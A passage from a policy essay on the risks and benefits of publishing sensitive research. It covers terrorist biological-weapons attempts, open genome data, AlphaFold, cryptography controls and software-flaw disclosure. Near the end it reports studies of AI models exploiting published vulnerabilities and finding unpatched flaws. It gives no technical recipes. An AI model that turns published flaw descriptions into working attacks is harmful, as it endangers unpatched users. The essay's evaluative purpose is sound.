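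Al-Zawahiri's account is probably incomplete. Al-Qaeda's formal structure had included a committee on weapons of mass destruction since the early 1990s, and bin Laden had called acquiring them a religious duty in 1998. George Tenet, a former head of the CIA, thought the Tokyo attack had prompted the group's interest. The message is good evidence that American warnings impressed one senior leader, but much weaker evidence that al-Qaeda would otherwise have ignored biological weapons, especially since Aum's attack had just been on the news around the world.

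Al-Zawahiri had also read most of one book on the subject and asked Atif to find others, along with articles from *Science* and medical journals. One of the books was *Peace or Pestilence* (1949), a warning against biological war by the same Theodor Rosebury whose work had impressed the Soviet leadership. Searchers later found a collection of 11 books and 21 journal papers near Kandahar, nearly all from the 1950s and 1960s. Leitenberg judged that about half of the books were too general to be much practical use, though some of the other material could have helped.

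In the message, al-Zawahiri suggested that the group needed more than reading, telling Atif that "looking for a specialist is the fastest, safest, and cheapest way". But al-Qaeda gave the project a budget of only $2,000 to $4,000 and had trouble finding the right person. Abdur Rauf Ahmed, a Pakistani microbiologist, went to Europe for the project. He failed to obtain a dangerous strain, complained about the lack of money and was unwilling to do the laboratory work himself. Al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000.

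Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian with a bachelor's degree, took over and spent some months in 2001 at a laboratory near Kandahar. The American-led invasion ended his work there, and Malaysian police arrested him that December. Leitenberg found no good evidence that al-Qaeda ever had a dangerous strain of anthrax. An American presidential commission took a more alarming view in 2005. It cited reports that the group had isolated an agent, which the commission did not name, but acknowledged doubts about their reliability.

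Asahara had drawn the opposite conclusion from similar American warnings. After his followers' repeated failures, he decided that the United States was exaggerating the danger of biological weapons to trick groups like his into wasting their time. Bleek doubts that the United States was doing this deliberately. Still, an exaggerated warning can lead an incompetent group away from weapons that it could have used. This is not a reliable defence, because the same warning might also reach someone competent.

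### The anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The letters included the words "Death to America" and "Allah is great", and many people at first suspected al-Qaeda or Iraq. The FBI eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland, had sent the letters and acted alone.

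Ivins died in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case. In 2011 a National Research Council panel found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores had come from. Some doubt about Ivins is therefore reasonable, but there is less doubt that preparing the spores took skill. Leitenberg, writing before the FBI named anyone, thought a professional had prepared them. He warned that nobody could tell what the letters implied about foreign terrorists until investigators had found the sender and ruled out a link to American biodefence.

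If the FBI was right that Ivins sent the anthrax letters, we can learn little from them about what an outsider could do with published research. Ivins had worked with anthrax for decades and had access to it through his job, so he did not need a published paper that al-Qaeda could also have read. Even so, he killed far fewer people than a man with ordinary guns can. Bergen compares him with Omar Mateen, who had no training from any terrorist group and shot 49 people dead in a Florida nightclub in 2016.

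The anthrax letters also drew much attention to biological weapons. Within four years the US government had appropriated almost $30 billion for defence against them, with very little analysis of the threat, according to the foreword to Leitenberg's monograph. Some of the money was well spent, but it also gave more people the training and access that Ivins had, and paid for some of the research behind later disputes over pathogen papers.

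### How much the failures can prove

These cases are few and unusual. Bleek counts Aum's programme and the anthrax letters as the only two known attempts by non-state actors to make biological agents and spread them through the air. Aum was disorganised and easily distracted, and al-Qaeda barely funded its project. A patient group with one good microbiologist might do much better than either. Bleek also stresses that Aum kept trying after each failure, so a failed attack may be an early sign of a successful one. The Soviet Union hid the scale of a programme with dozens of facilities, so historians may well have missed some smaller programmes.

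Others give Aum's failure more weight as evidence. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, infers that biological weapons may be much harder to make than many people had claimed, because the cult failed despite having money, dedicated staff and strong motivation. Pita and Gunaratna note that even the American and Soviet programmes, which had excellent teams from several disciplines, had to abandon some lines of research because of problems they met. Iraq's nuclear programme had the same trouble, despite its staff and the American reports it had.

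Later terrorist groups also had limited success with chemical weapons. At its height, the Islamic State had about 30,000 fighters and taxed a population larger than New York City's, but Bergen reports that it produced only crude chlorine bombs and a mustard gas weaker than that used in the First World War.

This is good evidence that money and journals are not enough, but it does not show that the skill is out of reach. The Soviet Union built working weapons from natural germs, and whoever sent the anthrax letters had the necessary training. Laboratory work can also become easier as equipment improves, and Bergen now worries that AI will make it easier still.

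If skill was the main obstacle before 2001, the movement of scientists should have mattered more than the movement of papers. Western governments clearly thought so. After the Soviet Union collapsed, they feared its weapons scientists would sell their skills abroad, and paid to convert some of the laboratories to civilian work. Leitenberg knew of only 10 to 12 researchers who had gone to Iran, most of them from ordinary academic institutes, and of none who had gone to Iraq or North Korea. Most emigrants went to countries such as the United States, Britain, Germany and Israel. The papers the Soviet scientists had read were available in libraries everywhere, but Leitenberg found no evidence that any other state had acquired germs from their programme.

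## Shared genomes and other open biological data, 1975 to 2026

The American biologists whose papers helped the Soviet weapons programme were themselves worried about genetic engineering, mostly about accidents. Paul Berg had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that normally lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and colleagues warned him that the bacterium might escape and spread cancer, so he put the experiment off. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking laboratories everywhere to postpone certain experiments of this kind. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how to resume them.

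The scientists at Asilomar restricted experiments but not publication. Most work could go ahead with precautions matched to the estimated danger, such as using weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. A few of the riskiest experiments had to wait. The feared epidemics never came. In 1979 American government scientists reported that they had put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and given these to mice, which almost never became infected. The US authorities relaxed most of their rules over the next few years, and Berg wrote in 2008 that scientists had since done millions of recombinant DNA experiments without incident. Because the hazard was apparently much smaller than people had feared, Asilomar is weak evidence on whether controlling experiments works better than controlling papers. The organisers had left biological weapons off the agenda, just as the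 Soviet Union was expanding its programme.

### The Bermuda agreement

The Human Genome Project, an international public effort to read the whole sequence of human DNA, began in 1990. Biologists were not used to sharing data on that scale. David Haussler, who helped put the first draft online, recalls in UC Santa Cruz Genomics Institute's *The broken promise that undermines human genome research* that successful investigators "held onto their own data as long as they could". From 1992 the project's American funders gave laboratories six months to release their findings. At a meeting in Bermuda in February 1996, the project's leaders cut the deadline to 24 hours.

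*The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the practice of constant data sharing to biologists who studied a nematode worm. Two of them, John Sulston and Robert Waterston, had found that it let scattered laboratories coordinate and check one another's work. They brought the practice to the Human Genome Project, whose leaders also hoped it would keep gene patents from obstructing research.

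Szilard's pact of 1939 had depended on persuading each laboratory separately. Laboratories had a financial reason to follow the Bermuda agreement, because the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for 90% of the human sequencing. Those that withheld data could expect it to count against their next grant application. Germany, Japan and France still needed exceptions, because their policies on publicly funded research conflicted with daily release. The agreement also didn't settle who would get the credit if a stranger analysed a sequence before the people who had produced it wrote their paper. The project's leaders revised the rules several times between 1998 and 2003 to address this.

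### What Celera's terms cost

In 1998 the biologist Craig Venter launched a company, Celera, to sequence the human genome within three years. It published an incomplete draft in 2001. Anyone could view the data on Celera's website, and academics could use them in non-commercial research. But users had to agree not to redistribute the data, and anyone who wanted to develop a product from them had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access. These terms no longer restricted the use of a gene once the public Human Genome Project had sequenced it too. Everyone expected the project to sequence all the genes by 2003, and it did.

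Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, measured the effect of Celera's restrictions on access to 1,682 of nearly 28,000 genes. By 2009 the average Celera gene had 1.2 papers on its links to diseases or other traits, compared with 2.1 for genes that the public project had released in 2001. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on 3% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the public ones.

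Some of this gap had nothing to do with Celera's terms. The public project had deliberately gone after some genes of known medical importance, so the ones left to Celera were less promising on average. Williams therefore also compared each gene with itself over time. In simplified form, she estimated

papers on a gene in a given year = (that gene's usual level) + (the general level that year) + β × (1 if only Celera had sequenced the gene, 0 otherwise).

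β came out at −0.11 papers a year, about 45% of the average. The chance that scientists had found at least a tentative link between the gene and some trait was also 8.3 percentage points lower while the terms applied.

She then compared Celera genes with one another. The public project re-sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and earlier interest in a gene did not predict when it was re-sequenced. New papers on the 2003 genes soon appeared at the same rate as papers on the 2002 genes, but knowledge about the 2003 genes did not catch up. The results are consistent with a permanent loss of one year's research for each extra year a gene spent under Celera's terms.

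Williams estimates that Celera's terms reduced later research and products by 20 to 30% overall. She also calculates that they prevented about 1,400 papers and 40 diagnostic tests, but those figures are probably too high because she based them on the unadjusted comparison. Researchers who avoided Celera genes may also have worked on public ones instead, in which case science as a whole lost less than she estimates. Celera may also have sped up genetics in general, since the public project moved its finishing date from 2005 to 2003 after the company announced its plans.

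These mild restrictions lasted two years at most and let academics read everything, yet they had a measurable effect on research years later.

### Why gene patents did less harm

Patents on genes do not appear to have caused a similar loss, so private ownership may not explain it. In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019), Bhaven Sampat and Williams compared genes in successful US patent applications with genes in rejected ones. They also made a second comparison based on chance, since some patent examiners are much more lenient than others and an application's success depended partly on which examiner it got. Neither comparison showed an important effect on later research or products, on average.

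The most likely explanation is that a patented gene's sequence is still public. The patent office publishes most applications after 18 months, granted or not. Anyone could read the sequences in both the granted and the rejected applications, so Sampat and Williams measured only the effect of the owner's exclusive rights. Academic scientists have said in surveys that they mostly ignore patents, and owners rarely sue them for it. They could not ignore Celera's terms as easily, because they had to accept them to get the data. The wartime secrecy orders that Gross studied fit the same pattern, since they kept inventions out of sight and later inventors built on those inventions less.

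Myriad Genetics used its patents to stop other American laboratories from offering tests for two genes linked to breast cancer, until the Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that nobody could patent naturally occurring DNA.

### Opening up engineered mice

A published paper may be of little use to a scientist who can't get the materials it describes. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled the patents on two ways of engineering mice for research. One, Cre-lox, lets scientists alter a gene in chosen tissues, and the other, Onco, produces mice prone to cancer. Scientists had described hundreds of these mice in journals, but researchers who wanted to use them had to buy expensive licences and send DuPont annual reports, and DuPont claimed rights over what they discovered. In 1998 and 1999 the NIH negotiated an end to these terms for academics. They then needed only a one-page form and a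 small fee, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016).

The agreements did not affect mice made by other methods, so Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009) used those mice as a comparison group in *Of Mice and Academics*. They tracked citations to the papers that first described some 2,000 kinds of mice, about a tenth of them covered by the agreements. In an earlier version of the study, cited by Williams, citations to papers on the newly accessible mice rose by 20 to 40% relative to the others. Most of the new citations came from researchers or institutions that had not used the mouse before. The citing papers also appeared in a wider range of journals and covered topics that nobody had previously connected with that mouse.

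This is the best evidence that open access regularly attracts unexpected users, as Fleming's penicillin paper once did. As with Celera, some of the gain may have displaced other research, if laboratories switched from one kind of mouse to another.

Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) found that scientists did not create fewer Cre-lox or Onco mice after the agreements, although the usual argument for restrictions is that people will invent less if others can use their inventions cheaply. The finding may not apply to industry, because academics also work for recognition, and a widely used mouse brings its creator many citations.

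### The SARS-CoV-2 genome

Chinese laboratories had the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19 more than a week before the public did. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had sequenced it by 2 January 2020. On 3 January China's National Health Commission told laboratories not to publish anything about the outbreak without permission. The same day, Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist in Shanghai, received a sample from a patient in Wuhan. His team had the genome by 5 January and warned the authorities that the virus was related to SARS, which had killed nearly 800 people in 2002 and 2003.

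On 11 January Edward Holmes, a colleague in Sydney, called Zhang, who was on a plane about to leave Shanghai, and asked for permission to release the genome. Zhang agreed, and Holmes posted it on the public website virological.org within the hour. The next day the authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification".

Other scientists used the genome almost at once. Christian Drosten's group in Berlin had already drafted a test from published genomes of related viruses. They checked it against the new sequence, and the World Health Organization (WHO) put their protocol online on 13 January. The same day, the NIH and the company Moderna settled on the sequence for their vaccine. They could work so fast partly because a 2017 paper on the coronavirus that causes MERS, another respiratory disease, had shown how to hold that virus's spike protein in the right shape for a vaccine. The first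 volunteer received Moderna's vaccine on 16 March. American regulators authorised it on 18 December, a week after the one from Pfizer and BioNTech.

Watson and colleagues (2022), in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases*, estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths from Covid-19 in their first year of use. Holmes's post was only a small part of the reason. Chinese government laboratories released their own genomes the same weekend, though perhaps only because his post forced them to. Without him and Zhang, vaccine developers might have waited anywhere from a day to a few weeks longer for a genome. If a week's delay had reduced the benefit by only 1%, 144,000 more people would have died.

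The genome could also have helped someone make the virus. Researchers in Switzerland rebuilt the virus from synthetic DNA within a week of receiving the fragments, and reported this in a preprint that February. But publishing the sequence added little danger, because the virus was already spreading from person to person and defenders needed the sequence far more than an attacker did. The risks and benefits are different for a pathogen that is not circulating, and the later disputes over limits on pathogen research were about such pathogens.

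### Pandemic preprints

Scientists also published findings on Covid-19 much faster than usual. Fraser and colleagues (2021), in *PLOS Biology*, counted more than 30,000 Covid-19 preprints in the first ten months of the pandemic. The worry was that unreviewed papers would mislead doctors and the public.

Brierley and colleagues (2022), also in *PLOS Biology*, checked this by comparing preprints from the early pandemic with the versions that journals later published. The conclusions in the abstract had changed in 17.2% of papers on Covid-19 and 7.2% of papers on other subjects. Most of the changes were minor, such as more cautious wording. This is fairly reassuring, but the study covered only preprints that a journal had accepted by the end of April 2020, so it may have missed the worst ones.

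In November 2020, Ahmed Elgazzar of Benha University in Egypt and his co-authors posted one of the most damaging preprints, which reported that ivermectin, a cheap antiparasitic drug, cut deaths from Covid-19 by about 90%. Other researchers included the trial in reviews that combined the results of many studies, and its large effect made the drug look effective overall. In July 2021 Jack Lawrence, a student in London, found copied text and impossible data in the preprint, including patients who had died before the trial began. The preprint server withdrew it. When Andrew Hill, a pharmacologist in Liverpool, and his colleagues removed suspect studies from their own review, the apparent effect on survival disappeared. Later large trials found no worthwhile benefit.

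The withdrawal did not stop people from taking ivermectin. In one week of August 2021, American pharmacies filled more than 88,000 prescriptions for it, up from about 3,600 per week before the pandemic. Elgazzar's preprint cannot account for all of the increase, because some doctors and politicians were promoting the drug before the preprint appeared.

Peer review might not have caught the problem. In May 2020 *The Lancet* published a study claiming that the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine increased deaths among Covid-19 patients, and the WHO paused part of a trial because of it. The journal retracted the paper 13 days later, when Surgisphere, the company that supplied the data, would not let independent auditors see them. In both cases, outsiders who wanted to look at the data exposed the problem. Lawrence could get Elgazzar's data, but Surgisphere's critics had to infer from inconsistent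 figures that something was wrong.

### The AlphaFold database

A protein's shape determines much of what it does, and finding the shape by experiment can take years and cost $100,000 or more. Since the 1990s, scientists who want to publish a structure have had to deposit it in the Protein Data Bank, which is free to everyone. Google DeepMind, an AI company in London, used these structures to train AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. In July 2021 the company released the code and about 365,000 predicted structures. A year later the free database of predictions covered more than 200 million proteins, nearly all those known.

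Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, treated the release as a natural experiment. For the 8% of proteins in their sample with a structure that scientists had already found by experiment, a prediction added little. For the rest, it was new information. The researchers counted papers on some 547,000 proteins from 2017 to 2024, leaving out papers that only reported a structure, and in effect calculated

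(papers on unsolved proteins, after ÷ before) ÷ (papers on solved proteins, after ÷ before).

If the AlphaFold release had made no difference, and research on unsolved and solved proteins would otherwise have grown at the same rate, the ratio of their growth would be 1. The ratio was between 1.16 and 1.25, depending on how papers covering several proteins were counted, and reached 1.35 to 1.40 by 2024. The two groups had followed similar trends before the release. Papers on unsolved proteins were also about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold by 2024, which makes another cause less likely. But solved proteins had started with at least nine times as many papers each, so a typical unsolved protein still got far less attention.

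Hill and Stein found no matching increase in early drug research, measured by published tests of whether a chemical binds to a protein. Their estimate is imprecise and excludes tests that drug companies don't publish. Researchers may also need to learn what a protein does before they have a reason to target it with a drug.

Experimenters went on depositing structures at about the same rate after the release. Many used a prediction as a starting point for interpreting their own measurements, especially for unfamiliar proteins. In *AI in Science*, a study supported by Google DeepMind, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) reported that researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 deposited 45 to 49% more experimental structures. They acknowledge that they cannot rule out other differences between researchers who adopted it and those who did not. Since total deposits hardly changed, much of the difference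 they reported probably arose because productive laboratories were more likely to adopt the tool.

There is better evidence that AlphaFold changed what scientists chose to study. The share of structural biologists' projects devoted to new kinds of protein had been falling for years, by 1.2 percentage points a year. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, found that the decline stopped after the release. By late 2024 the share was 4.4 points above its earlier trend. The change came mainly from papers that cited AlphaFold, and from proteins whose shape it had predicted with high confidence. Hill and Stein, however, cite work by Qian (2026) suggesting that within narrow classes of protein, scientists have moved away from the proteins that AlphaFold predicts best.

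None of these studies compares free predictions with the same predictions sold under licence, so they can't separate the effect of openness from the effect of the technology. Celera's record suggests that charging for access would have reduced the benefit. But biologists would still have had an alternative to DeepMind, because a group at the University of Washington published RoseTTAFold, a similar but less accurate program, on the same day in July 2021 that DeepMind published its paper.

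DeepMind and its partner, the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, left viral proteins out of the database for safety reasons, according to Hill and Stein. But the code was public, so anyone with a suitable computer could predict the viral proteins' structures, and other scientists have since published large collections of them.

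## Cryptography and software flaws: publication against official advice, 1976 to 2026

The American government's own experts opposed publication in cryptography, the study of secret codes, whereas the governments that paid for the Human Genome Project wanted its results published. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, had few academic rivals until the 1970s. University researchers then began to publish strong encryption methods, and officials objected. Programmers later began to publish the security flaws they found in other people's software, which software companies opposed.

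Two people who wanted to exchange coded messages used to have to agree on a secret key beforehand. This was workable for embassies but impractical for a shop with a million customers. In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a solution, public-key cryptography, in which each person has a public key that anyone can use to encrypt a message and a linked private key that is needed to read it. Diffie and Hellman also showed how two strangers can agree on a secret while an eavesdropper listens. Suppose Alice and Bob start from two public numbers, 5 and 23. Alice secretly picks 6, raises 5 to the power 6, divides by 23 and announces the remainder, 8. Bob secretly picks 15, does the same calculation with it and announces 19. Alice then raises 19 to the power 6, Bob raises 8 to the power 15, and after dividing by 23 both get a remainder of 2, which is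 their shared secret. When the numbers are hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way for an eavesdropper with an ordinary computer to find the secret.

In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) described RSA, a practical system for encrypting messages with a public key. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, had already worked out both the Stanford and MIT methods by 1974, according to Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, but GCHQ did not reveal this until 1997. Since separate groups made the same discoveries within a few years, withholding the Stanford and MIT work would probably have delayed public-key cryptography without preventing it.

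### The NSA and the universities

In July 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which had published Diffie and Hellman's paper, received a letter from a member named Joseph Meyer. He warned that publishing research on encryption might break the law on arms exports. He gave only his home address, but reporters found that he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee concluded that he had acted on his own initiative, according to Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982).

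Hellman had already tried to find out which subjects the NSA wanted him to avoid, but its staff would not tell him. He and two students were due to present their work at Cornell University that October. Stanford's lawyer told Hellman that publishing was legal, but that the university could not go to jail for him if a court disagreed (Corrigan-Gibbs, 2014). Hellman, whom Stanford could defend more easily, gave the students' talks while they stood on the stage. Nobody prosecuted them. Meanwhile, about 7,000 people wrote to MIT for a copy of the RSA report.

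The Patent Office could still keep inventions secret, as it could during the Second World War. In 1978 it ordered George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, not to disclose an encryption device he had invented. He faced two years in prison if he disobeyed, and the office did not explain the order or tell him how long it would last. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. After widespread protests, the office lifted both orders within the year.

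The NSA also reviewed applications to the National Science Foundation, a government agency that funds university research, and had approved the grant that Rivest later used to develop RSA. According to an internal NSA history, his proposal was so general "that the Agency did not spot the threat". The best-informed reviewers in the country missed RSA, so it is hard to see how screening proposals could have stopped it.

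Admiral Bobby Inman, who became director of the NSA in the month of Meyer's letter, first sought a law to restrict publication. When it became clear that Congress would not pass one, he turned to voluntary review. A group that included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's own lawyer agreed on a procedure. Authors would send the agency their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal, and could refuse any changes it requested. Only Davida voted against it. By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, and the authors resolved both cases with the agency.

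Wallerstein thought the scheme would be hard to copy elsewhere, because cryptography then had only a few dozen researchers publishing fewer than 100 papers a year, and one agency could judge them all. Gregory Breit's committee on uranium papers had worked in similar conditions in 1940, and had the further advantage that most authors shared its fears. The NSA's scheme started too late to review the most important papers, and it broke down after about a decade as the uses of cryptography multiplied.

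### Export controls

Officials had more success controlling products. The government classed encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence for each foreign customer, as Diffie and Landau explain in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2000). From 1992 the government eased exports of some products with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion (2⁴⁰) possible values, and a personal computer of the time could try them all in about a month. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 56-bit key would take about 65,000 (2¹⁶) times as long.

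The controls also weakened security inside the United States. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad and did not want to build two versions of each product, so its American customers often got weak encryption too. Some of the damage outlasted the rules. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys, and that an attacker could trick some browsers into using them.

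Free programs were harder to control. In 1991 Philip Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and it soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him and dropped the case in 1996. MIT Press printed the program's code as a book, in a typeface that was easy for a computer to scan, and the government did not try to stop it. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, claimed a free-speech right to publish encryption code online and won in two courts, but new export rules ended the case before a final ruling.

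The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) reviewed the whole of the government's encryption policy and concluded that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages. Of the 16 committee members, 13 had security clearances. The committee expected real losses to policing and intelligence, and recommended relaxing the controls gradually to give the agencies time to adapt. The government lifted most of the controls in 2000, after online commerce had created a large demand for encryption and foreign companies had begun to meet it. Diffie and Landau opposed the controls but judge that they had worked for 40 of their 50 years.

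### Which predictions held

In 1979 Inman warned that unrestrained discussion of cryptography would seriously damage the interception of foreign communications. Robert Kibler, an NSA mathematician, predicted that year that better commercial products would hamper the agency's analysts. He thought the "surest hardship" would be losing its technical lead as the rest of the world learned. In 1982 Inman told a scientific meeting that a "tidal wave" of public anger over Soviet use of American technology would bring laws restricting publication, according to a news report reprinted in *Twelve year flashback to Admiral Bobby Inman* (1994).

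Congress passed no such laws, but Kibler was right that the NSA would lose its lead. Inman's fear that publication would harm interception is harder to judge. He later told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreign countries had encrypted less of their traffic than he expected, so the damage was smaller than he had feared. This is weak evidence that publication was harmless, because export controls probably limited the use of encryption. Bomgardner, writing for the NSA's history centre, concludes that the agency continued to do its job successfully. Outsiders cannot check this without knowing which messages the agency failed to read.

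Public figures on American police wiretaps show only 15 orders between 2001 and 2014 in which police met encryption they could not break, the first in 2012 (Mercatus Center, 2016). There were 11 more in 2015, which The Intercept's *Official tally of wiretaps belies government scare stories about encryption* (2016) presented as evidence that officials were exaggerating. The figures U.S. Courts published for 2024 and 2025 were very different.

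| Period | Wiretaps | Encryption that police could not break | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2014 | 32,539 | 15 | 0.05% |
| 2015 | 4,148 | 11 | 0.3% |
| 2024 | 2,297 | 533 | 23% |
| 2025 | 1,735 | 486 | 28% |

The warnings about policing were therefore right, but several decades early. Messaging apps such as WhatsApp had turned on end-to-end encryption by default, so even the company carrying a message could not read it. The table may understate the loss if police no longer request wiretaps they expect to fail. It also leaves out what police have gained. People now keep far more of their lives on phones and computers, and the Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and Technology* notes that investigators have more digital material than before. Police can also break into devices. In 2020 French and Dutch police got into EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with criminals,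 and by 2023 this had led to more than 6,500 arrests worldwide.

Public-key cryptography also protects billions of payments and private messages. Nobody has measured these benefits against the losses, but some officials have changed their minds about the balance. Inman said in 2014 that if he were deciding again, he would want to know how quickly researchers could put strong encryption into use, and he cited the theft of designs for the American F-35 fighter jet. In December 2024, after Chinese hackers had broken into American telephone companies, the US government's cybersecurity agency advised senior officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging.

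### Unexplained numbers

The NSA also influenced the official standards that most companies follow. In the 1970s it asked IBM to shorten the key of the Data Encryption Standard to 48 bits, and persuaded it to accept 56. The standard also contained tables of numbers whose design IBM and the NSA would not explain, and academics suspected that they hid a backdoor, a weakness that would let the NSA read messages. In 1990 two Israeli cryptographers published a powerful new method of attack, and the tables proved unusually resistant to it. IBM's designers had already known about the method and had kept it secret at the NSA's request.

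A later standard, adopted in 2000, aroused similar suspicions. It uses elliptic curves, the solutions to equations of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, to create digital signatures. The NSA supplied a long number, called a seed, for each curve. Anyone can obtain b by putting the seed through a hash function, a scrambling procedure that is impractical to reverse. This kept the NSA from choosing b directly, but it could have tried many seeds until one produced a curve with a weakness only it knew about. The NSA had not explained where the seeds came from. Jerry Solinas, the employee said to have chosen them, remembered hashing a joke about giving himself and a colleague a raise, but he had forgotten the wording. He died in 2023.

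Cook (2026) points out in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that there was reason to suspect the curves, because the NSA had put a backdoor in another standard, a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. Juniper used that generator in its firewalls. In 2015 the company found that intruders had changed one of the generator's constants, which probably let them read traffic the firewalls were supposed to protect.

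In October 2026, Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* explained where the elliptic-curve seeds came from. The company's AI model had traced them to an ordinary random number generator that somebody had started from the computer's clock in 1997 and 1998. Valsorda, who had offered a reward for the answer three years earlier, confirmed this in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026) by writing his own version of the program.

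The method left the NSA little room to cheat. Two years contain about 63 million seconds. Even if the NSA could have picked any of them, and any of the first 16 suitable curves that each one produced, it would have had only about a billion (2³⁰) choices. The most worrying attack that anyone had proposed relied on about 2⁷⁰ choices, a trillion times as many. The NSA published only about half of the valid seeds that the program produces, and nobody knows why it left out the rest.

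This silence seems to have done real but modest harm. Valsorda writes that practitioners had no serious concerns even before the answer came, but that speculation damaged confidence in a sound system, especially among non-specialists. Robinson (2026), in *A Good Day for Cryptography*, also thinks the doubt reduced trust. Nobody has measured the effect. The NSA could easily have avoided the doubt by publishing its program in 2000 or by taking the seeds from the digits of π, as the designers of a rival set of curves did in 2005.

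### From discovery to repair

Publishing an encryption method gives people a new way to protect themselves. Publishing a software flaw helps people repair it but also shows attackers where to look, so the effect depends on how quickly people make the repair.

1. Someone discovers the flaw. If attackers use it before the software's maker knows about it, it is called a zero-day.
2. An honest discoverer reports it privately to the maker. If it affects many products, a coordinating body may pass on the report.
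3. The maker writes and tests a repair, called a patch.
4. The maker releases the patch with a short public notice, and the discoverer may publish more detail then or later. Even without the detail, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to work out what was wrong.
5. Users install the patch. Those who delay are in more danger than before, because more attackers now know about the flaw.

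Many software makers used to ignore private reports of flaws. In 1993 programmers set up the Bugtraq mailing list to force companies to act by publishing flaws in full. Coordinated disclosure developed as a compromise. From 2000 the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University normally published flaws 45 days after receiving a report, whether or not the maker had a patch. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has given makers 90 days since 2014.

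In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) used records from CERT and the security firm SecurityFocus to test whether publishing a flaw makes software companies patch it faster. At any given moment, a company that had not yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so if the flaw was public. Companies also patched serious flaws faster. The result fits what the founders of Bugtraq had expected, though the flaws that became public early may have differed in other ways from the rest.

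In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) searched records from 11 million computers for attacks that used a software flaw before its disclosure. They found 18 such flaws, 11 of which nobody had previously recognised as zero-days. Attackers had used the flaws for an average of 312 days before disclosure, so the lack of disclosure had not protected the victims. After disclosure, however, the number of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times.

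A rough calculation shows how much then depends on patching. Suppose the number of successful attacks is proportional to

(number of attempts) × (share of computers without the patch).

If disclosure multiplies the attempts by 100, there will be more successful attacks than before until 99% of computers have the patch. A temporary rise may still be better than leaving everyone exposed indefinitely to the few who already knew. Automatic updates can bring a browser patch to most users within days. Companies often take longer to patch equipment that they can't easily switch off. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations had fully fixed only about 54% of the attacked flaws in devices such as firewalls, and had taken a median of 32 days.

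Attackers have become much faster. The security firm Mandiant put the average time from a patch to the first known attack at 63 days for 2018 and 2019, and 5 days for 2023. VulnCheck, which keeps a list of flaws known to have been attacked, reported in January 2026 that attackers had used about 29% of the flaws it added in 2025 on or before the day they were published, up from about 24% in 2024. Publication cannot have caused the attacks that came before it. Both firms' figures cover only flaws known to have been attacked, which are a small share of all those published.

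### How AI changes the race

AI can help attackers turn a published description of a flaw into a working attack. Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, tested GPT-4 on 15 known flaws. It exploited 87% of them when given their published descriptions and 7% without them. The sample was small, but few other experiments isolate the effect of publication so clearly.

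Newer models need much less help. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected organisations, had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched at the time. Models that find flaws easily strengthen the argument for publishing a flaw because others would find it anyway, but they also strengthen the argument for waiting until a patch is ready, because many more people can use a published notice to mount an attack.

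Defenders can use the same tools. In August 2025 the US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, held the final of a contest for AI systems that repair software. The systems found 54 of the flaws the organisers had planted and correctly patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 a task. AI may therefore shorten the third step, writing the patch, almost as much as the first. It does less to speed up installation, since a hospital still has to find a safe time to restart its equipment.

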